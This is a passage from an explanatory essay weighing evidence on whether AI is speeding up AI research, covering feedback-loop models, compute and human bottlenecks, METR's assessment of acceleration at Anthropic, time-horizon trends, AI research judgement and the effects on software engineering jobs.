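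Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the inputs come from sparse data gathered over different periods. The model also omits experiments' need for computing power, which could prevent an explosion, and the possibility of AI with better research judgement than any person, which could cause one. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the simulations. Estimates of how fast it improves range from about 10% a year to more than threefold, so better measurements could change the result substantially in either direction.

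### Is the loop strong enough already?

People still do much of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

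On past trends, gaining a point requires roughly 15% more software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which implies an r of about 1. A 15% gain in efficiency therefore takes about 15% more effort. The loop sustains itself only if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive, which is enough to gain the next point.

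Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points from February 2025, and in 2026 its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to that rate. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably weaker than this, but they also think the loop is getting stronger.

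Different estimates could push this result in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But a METR survey of technical workers found a productivity gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2–4% per point, which would leave the loop far too weak.

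The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, concluding in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published in September, that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, but by their own figures the loop has more than half the required strength. The choice of productivity data could explain much of the gap. With the METR survey's figures, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

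Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold, or about 7% for each doubling of tokens. This is good evidence that AI activity is a poor measure of research progress, but weaker evidence about progress itself, because researchers may have chosen better experiments and a shortage of chips may have limited how many they could run.

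Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and that companies need better AI just to maintain their pace. METR's later report of faster progress at Anthropic counts against the first point, although Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

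These estimates differ largely because they describe different stages of automation. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a period when people still do much of it, so their result is compatible with a later explosion. Naam expects diminishing returns to prevent an explosion even after full automation. That is possible, but today's data can't confirm it, because extra AI effort now often has to wait for a person.

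### What could slow the loop down?

Computing power is probably the most serious constraint. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing power for the final training runs of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold without adding chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

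The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better software doesn't solve this by itself. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes the final training run more powerful, so the experiment needed to learn about that run grows too.

But researchers don't always need experiments that large. They already use small models to predict some features of much larger ones, and a large AI workforce might improve these predictions or choose its experiments more carefully. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large useful experiments must be.

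Past progress also depended on larger training runs. Researchers who retrained older types of models attributed a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 mostly to methods that work best at large scale. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If companies stopped adding chips, software progress might therefore slow sharply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for methods suited to large training runs because they expected ever more chips. With a fixed supply, they might look for and find different methods.

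Even if software progress stalls, AI could help produce more computing power. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe further feedback loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. These would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and three other co-authors add an economic loop, in which higher output can pay for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

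These wider loops would keep progress gradual for longer, because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of chips could therefore delay an explosion by years without preventing it.

The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. But models can learn some AI research from automatic checks, as they do mathematics and programming. For example, an agent can change training code and see whether the model learns faster. In fields where checks are slower, such as biology, a data shortage could still hold back progress.

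AI could speed up AI research unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to speed up easily checked work, such as making training code run faster, than to improve at everything. Some of those improvements also have low limits. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed. Progress might surge for a while, then slow when the remaining problems need a different kind of idea.

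**Duplicated effort.** A million copies of one model may try many of the same things. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that adding agents helps a company solve many problems sooner but helps much less with harder ones. If that is right, Chan and colleagues' 20 million AI researchers could do the work of far fewer than 20 million human researchers.

The introduction to Naam's post mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Many people credit the solution to a large group of agents. But one success doesn't show how much a thousand more agents would have added, and mathematicians can check a proof more reliably than a laboratory can judge a research strategy. A company can also use its research to improve each agent, not just to run more of them. If a single brilliant researcher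 can do what a crowd of mediocre ones can't, improvements in ability could matter more than they do in the usual formula.

An improved AI has to complete some research, and the company often has to train a new model, before the next round of improvement can begin. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this delay makes runaway growth harder to reach than earlier models implied. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, so capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however much each round adds. It could do so only if the time per round shrank towards zero quickly enough.

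Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the model, AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. After four years, they have doubled the speed infinitely many times. In practice, the doublings would stop when factories could not produce new chips any faster.

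Software has similar limits. In the example with an r of 1.5, the seventh doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run can take now. To keep accelerating after that, the company would have to shorten its training runs, gain more than one doubling from each, or improve its existing model without retraining it from scratch. All of these are possible, but nobody knows how much more acceleration they would allow.

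Ord expects growth to speed up as the rounds get shorter, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. This weakens the case for infinite growth more than the case for a dangerous speed-up, and few people in the field literally expected infinite growth. If each round took three months and doubled efficiency, software would become 16 times as efficient every year, compared with about three times on the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress each year.

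### How long would people remain necessary?

Some research tasks still require people. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI is making research much easier but does not expect this to cause a fast takeoff.

How much people limit research depends on the share of tasks they have to do. Tadepalli's main setting for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one research task can replace another, is 0.61. At that value, if people have to do half of the tasks and AI does the rest without limit, research output can rise to at most about six times its starting level. If people have to do only a tenth, the ceiling is about 370 times the starting level, so they would still be indispensable but would do little to keep progress slow.

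The slow view therefore depends on people's share of research staying above zero and shrinking slowly. In Tadepalli's calibration, the capability condition for an explosion holds if software progress halves that share in about two years or less. Tadepalli estimates that this halving takes about seven months.

That estimate depends heavily on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes in half its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and that research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests. Under these assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that pace, and with computing power still growing, the human share of the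 work would fall from a half to a tenth in about eight months.

The real decline is probably slower. METR's tests use self-contained tasks, and a system that succeeds half the time still needs someone to find its failures. The time a task takes a person also doesn't capture some kinds of difficulty. An experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to see that an experiment isn't worth running, but an AI that can't make that judgement could waste weeks of computing time. If the human share halved every five years instead, it would take almost twelve years to fall from a half to a tenth.

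Some people in the industry expect AI research to stop needing humans much sooner. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate time horizons to project that AI will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. People will still be needed into the 2030s only if these trends slow or the judgement that the tests miss is hard to automate.

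## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most estimates of the feedback loop rely on public data, but AI companies use their newest models in-house before anyone outside can test them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records to find out whether progress there had accelerated and how much AI had contributed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and AI use.

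*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. The estimate therefore depends on test scores that Anthropic supplied.

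### What did METR find?

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

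The interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how one analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the apparent acceleration didn't happen. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would probably make 1.4 too low for Anthropic.

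Any such index also has a more basic problem. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody can say how fast AI is improving without a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of heat. No measure of AI has this property. If points on AECI became easier to earn after October 2025, scores would have risen faster even if nothing else had changed.

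Before METR's assessment, a sceptic could attribute the whole acceleration to one model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of earlier models when it appeared in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with unusually large amounts of computing power, in which case progress would slow again with later models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the public models fit this explanation but the scores of unreleased models rule it out. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

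METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it says this figure is substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which fits the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

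Outsiders can't check that figure. METR notes at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore judge the public case for a faster pace, but they have to trust METR on the cause. METR has no obvious motive to exaggerate, and its conclusion surprised people who had studied the question closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

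Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, uses a factor of two as a threshold. Models cross it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given the error bars, but few readers of the public version would have guessed that Anthropic was so close to the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was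 low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has roughly doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material.

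AI progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If each triples the effective power of AI every year, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would square that annual gain to 81-fold. If training runs kept growing at the old rate, they would still contribute a factor of three, so algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up by 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the overall acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. The estimate assumes that the growth rate of training compute has not changed much, which fits METR's finding.

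Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so faster researchers alone do not speed up algorithms in proportion. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives the range of 4 to 9. This range depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights, and the table shows the results for other weights.

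| Weight of labour in the formula | Labour speed-up needed for twice the algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up needed for three times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The formula also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments at one. If the elasticity were 0.5, with equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double algorithmic progress. Tripling it would require AI to also help researchers learn more from each experiment.

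Cotra's last step accounts for diminishing returns. Companies used to offset the growing difficulty of research by hiring more people and buying more chips. When a company moves twice as fast, it uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, but its human workforce grows no faster. AI therefore has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, researchers need to be about ten times as fast as they would be without AI, though "substantially more or less is plausible". This assumes that the accelerated period has already lasted long enough to make new ideas noticeably harder to find.

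A tenfold speed-up in this sense is a very strong claim, because it means that researchers get ten days of thinking, reading, typing and talking out of every day. Having ten times as many researchers would help less. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied the same standard to a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic would have to find AI as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, which the post called very unlikely at the time.

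Cotra's calculation squares the speed-up in algorithms, so it magnifies any error in the starting figure. If training runs and algorithms contribute equally and AI causes all the acceleration, an overall speed-up of 1.4 implies that researchers are only about three times as fast. An overall speed-up of three, which METR would not find surprising, implies that they are 25 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up for researchers is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but the public data do not rule out a much smaller one.

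### Why self-reported speed-ups mislead

Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up is close to the roughly twelvefold one that Anthropic staff informally report from using internal models. But METR's own research suggests that people can't judge such speed-ups accurately, which makes these reports weaker support for the tenfold figure.

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to shorten their work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%.

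The slowdown found in the 2025 trial is out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data collected with later tools. Developers from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. This probably understated the benefit, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed some of the work where AI helps most. A clean repeat of the 2025 trial may no longer be possible, because it is hard to find developers willing to work without AI.

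The slowdown matters less than the developers' misjudgement of it, since they were wrong about the direction of the effect even after doing the work. Anthropic's surveys have the same problem. METR (2026) reviewed one that the company had cited as evidence that its model could not yet automate research, and judged that it provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Unreliable self-reports can therefore make AI's effect look smaller as well as larger than it is.

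Counting code avoids relying on people's memory, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implies that coding tools alone make researchers more than twice as fast. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion, which holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. It may not be, since a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

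METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence than any of these because it measures the models that came out of the research. If AI had only produced useless code and made researchers feel faster, the index would not have risen more quickly. For the same reason, the agreement between Cotra's figure of ten and the staff's figure of twelve is best treated as a coincidence until someone measures the labour speed-up directly.

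### How much of the research does AI lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate sorts work into levels of automation according to how large a part Claude plays. The 26% covers work that Claude led under human supervision, and the estimate put no work at the highest level.

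A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is extremely fast, and few advocates of the slow view would have predicted it. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model may misjudge who made the decision that mattered. For example, a project's success may depend on the five minutes a researcher spent rejecting a bad plan, even if Claude did most of the work by spending two days carrying out a better one.

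The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz cites this as another way to reach METR's conclusion. The projection is a simple extrapolation from a few months of data, and it assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude has already taken on. That assumption is doubtful because companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, but models are also improving much faster than they were in February.

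Narayanan distinguishes delegating tasks to AI from the later steps towards an intelligence explosion. Anthropic clearly delegates many tasks. The zero at the top of its scale shows that it has not reached full automation, yet METR's assessment indicates that it is already making faster progress. The steps therefore need not come in the order Narayanan lists them, and AI can speed up research considerably before a company removes people from it.

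### Longer tasks

The most widely cited evidence of faster progress is the growth of METR's time horizons. In March 2025, METR estimated that they had been doubling about every seven months, which is slightly more than tripling each year. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that growth had reached about tenfold a year. It expected the pace to drop again in 2026 or 2027, arguing that companies had recently begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep increasing its share of their budgets indefinitely.

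In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart.

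In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of improvement is therefore more reliable than a claim that a given model "can do 12-hour tasks". The rate could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

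*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth on METR's chart may have come from models passing through this easier range. Current models are well beyond it, so this cannot explain the gains of 2026.

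METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks, and its full title includes a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on those.

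### Can AI tell good research from bad?

One of the new tasks asked models to design evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. This task is especially relevant because designing good tests is part of AI research. METR's staff are unusually well qualified to judge the designs, since evaluating AI is their own work, but they might hold them to a standard that many human applicants would fail. It would help to know how often they find a person's design useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

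Baig, Joren and Benton studied a narrower skill in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. On so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

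The lack of improvement is striking because the newer models did so much better than their predecessors on almost everything else. If judgement improved with general ability, theirs should have improved too. But experts disagree about proposals, and they rated these ideas before anyone knew which would work, so a model could disagree with them and be right. A better test would be to have models predict the results of experiments that researchers have run but not published.

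Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, argued in November 2026 that AI's poor research judgement may not matter much, because results in AI research can be checked, as they can in mathematics. Mathematicians also used to think their subject required taste, and AI advanced quickly in it once computers could check the proofs. A laboratory can check many AI research ideas automatically too, so it can make up for poor judgement by trying thousands and keeping the ones that work.

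The comparison is good for part of AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for instance, people and AI agents compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, which is easy to measure. But unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at full scale can be very expensive. Other questions, such as whether a company's model is honest or whether a new evaluation measures anything important, have no obvious score and can't be checked automatically as a proof can. The useless evaluation designs are evidence that AI still finds work on such questions hard.

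Data on past progress support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work where answers are harder to check. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. METR's twofold estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. If Patel is right, AI could improve very quickly at everything researchers can score, while people still choose what to score. That would make AI far better at coding and mathematics, and perhaps at designing more efficient models, but AI safety research might fall behind because so much of it is hard to score.

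### What becomes of the slow view?

METR's findings most strongly undercut the claim that AI is not yet speeding up its own development. They also weaken the idea that human bottlenecks already keep research close to its old pace. The pace of progress has probably doubled even though people still supervise all of Anthropic's research.

It is less clear whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra points out that if it compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. A single doubling could come from a self-reinforcing loop or from a one-off gain as companies adopt a powerful new tool. If the gain is one-off, progress would stay at about twice the old rate or slow down again as ideas got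 harder to find. Another year of measurements at Anthropic, and a first set at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, should show which is happening.

This evidence barely affects the argument about diffusion, which concerns change outside the laboratory. The slow view's claim that people remain necessary for research judgement also still stands, and the tests of November 2026 are some of the best evidence for it. But the slow view now depends on that claim more than it did a year ago. If people contribute mainly by choosing questions and rejecting bad answers, the claim supports the slow view only if those decisions are both hard to automate and frequent enough to slow the rest of the research.

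## What would people still do as AI takes on more of the work?

If researchers end up mostly choosing questions and rejecting bad answers, their jobs will resemble those the slow view predicts for office workers in general. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare knowledge work to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. AI has compressed the middle layer, but they expect the outer two to resist automation however capable AI becomes. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but has to keep it under control.

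Narayanan predicts that nothing would change abruptly even if AI could do every task in most office jobs. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks and is hard to specify, such as noticing that two departments mean different things by "customer".

### One project from start to finish

Suppose a clinic loses money because patients miss appointments, and it wants software to send them reminders. Someone first has to decide whether reminders are the right project. Patients may be missing appointments because the phone line is always too busy for them to cancel. AI can suggest causes its manager hasn't considered, but the clinic still has to choose which problem to spend money on.

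A developer then specifies what the software should do, including which patients get a message and how much the message may reveal if a relative sees it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this stage takes surprisingly long, and that teams who rush it have more trouble later. An AI agent can propose sensible rules, but someone has to tell it what the clinic has promised its patients. Once the rules are clear, the agent can write most of the code.

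While testing the program, the developer discovers that receptionists write late changes on paper because the booking system is slow, so the software would remind people about appointments that no longer exist. Nobody had listed finding this out as a task. An agent can easily deal with the problem once someone can describe it, so the hard part of this kind of work is mainly learning enough to describe the problem.

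Finally, someone has to answer for the result. If a message reveals a pregnancy to a patient's parents, the clinic has to explain itself and keep it from happening again. In practice, a team moves back and forth between these stages, but separating them makes the disagreement easier to see.

| Stage | People's part now | Slow view | Fast view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | People decide, often with AI's suggestions | People face larger decisions as AI takes over smaller ones | AI chooses better than people do |
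| Specifying it | People set the aims and limits, and AI fills in details | This becomes a larger part of many jobs | AI works out what the client needs |
| Doing it | AI writes most of the code at some companies | AI does nearly all of it | AI does all of it |
| Checking it | AI runs tests, and people review important work | This becomes a larger part of many jobs | AI checks AI, and people mostly add delay |
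| Answering for it | People and organisations are liable | Law and custom keep it that way | People may answer for work they can't judge |

Radiology gives some support to the slow view. In a 2025 remark quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Narayanan said that the number of radiologists was growing, although he knew of no task they did better than AI. He suspected that economists miss something when they treat jobs as bundles of tasks. He suggested that people find this model plausible for other people's jobs because they don't see all the nuances.

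Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* gives several reasons why firms keep tasks together. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. In customer service, one manager said separating routine questions from delicate ones would require so much switching between AI and staff that "the coordination cost would be too high". And if AI drafts a document that a person signs, it can be hard to tell which of them caused a mistake.

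But switching costs can also work against people. Suppose an insurance claim takes five steps, and AI is better than a person at all but the third. If having a person do that step avoids $5 of errors on average, but reading the file first takes $20 of the person's time, the insurer saves money by giving AI the whole claim. So people could lose work that they still do better than AI, once AI does most of the steps around it. Werdmuller (2026) similarly argues in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon* that to take a person's job, AI only has to be good enough and cheap enough for someone to decide that the replacement is profitable.

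### What happened to software engineers?

Software engineering is the best test so far, because AI is furthest along there and few regulations limit its use. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct the work and review code instead of writing it themselves. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, though this overstates the gain in productivity.

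Narayanan says that AI can now write nearly all the code at many companies, but software output has not exploded and engineers have not become obsolete. In 2025, many people expected both to follow. Teams release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off.

Part of the explanation is that writing code was often a minor part of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review of earlier studies, which put coding at anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time. If coding takes a share c of the time, AI makes it eight times as fast, and nothing else changes, then:

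output compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c/8)

Output rises by about 9% if c is 9%, and slightly more than doubles if c is 61%. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. The formula gives a 30% gain if coding used to take about a quarter of the time. Even if coding then became instant, the gain would rise only to about 36%, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that perfecting the middle layer would change little.

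This calculation is rough. Eight times as many lines doesn't mean coding became eight times as fast, because AI may write longer code than a person would. Developers may also put more into each release, in which case the 30% figure understates how much more software people are getting. Still, the gap between eightfold and 30% is so large that something other than typing code must have been slowing most projects down.

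The number of American software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI, according to a study by Federal Reserve economists that Narayanan and Kapoor summarise. Three years at that rate would leave the profession roughly 9% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true effect is smaller, because the study misses engineers who have started working for themselves. Even so, the slowdown means substantially fewer jobs for people trying to enter the field.

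Reports of mass layoffs are weak evidence that AI is already replacing workers. When the social media company Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, its chief executive mainly cited AI, but an activist investor had been demanding savings. Many of the cuts also fell on the augmented-reality division, whereas AI should have affected programmers throughout the company. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts because they expected AI to help, and only 2% because of AI they were already using.

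New York has asked companies since March 2025 whether AI contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report this. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that firms usually respond to AI by hiring more slowly, because firing people is expensive and loses their knowledge. The lack of reported AI layoffs is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse but weak evidence that AI isn't replacing anyone.

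The split between programmers and engineers fits the sandwich model better. American labour statistics have counted them separately for over two decades. Programmers mostly write code that others have specified, while engineers do more of the work of deciding what to build and delivering it. The number of programmer jobs has been falling since long before coding agents existed, and those jobs pay much less than engineering jobs.

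Cheaper software could also increase the demand for engineers. People can eat only so much, so machines that made farming more productive left fewer jobs on farms. Demand for software has no obvious limit, and the number of programmers in America grew from almost none in 1950 to millions today. This precedent holds only if making more software still takes more engineers. If agents learn to specify and check routine programs, the world could have far more software without needing more engineers.

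### How much checking does AI's code need?

The SWE-chat dataset records how open-source developers use coding agents. The developers kept only 44% of the code the agents wrote, and they asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code. When they told an agent what to build without supervising it or reviewing the result, which is called *vibe coding*, their changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes made by people alone. Because the developers volunteered to take part, Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw strong conclusions from the dataset alone.

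Willison, who uses AI agents heavily, has said that supervising them leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. This supports the prediction that directing and checking AI will take up more of people's time. But employers who pay for that time have good reason to look for agents that need less supervision.

These findings are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the outer layers resist automation for reasons other than AI's limited abilities. Developers throw away code and look for security flaws largely because the agents make mistakes. Better agents would make fewer, so some of today's checking should disappear as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can still choose to keep humans accountable through law and professional norms once the technical reasons are gone. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about what societies will choose.

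### How did Alpöge and Claude divide the work?

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that, if true, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026. He described his work with Claude in a short note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

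Alpöge contributed most of the direction early on. He was working on combining two different ideas that already worked together in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. This is close to the human role that the slow view describes, since he chose a promising approach before anyone could have listed the remaining tasks.

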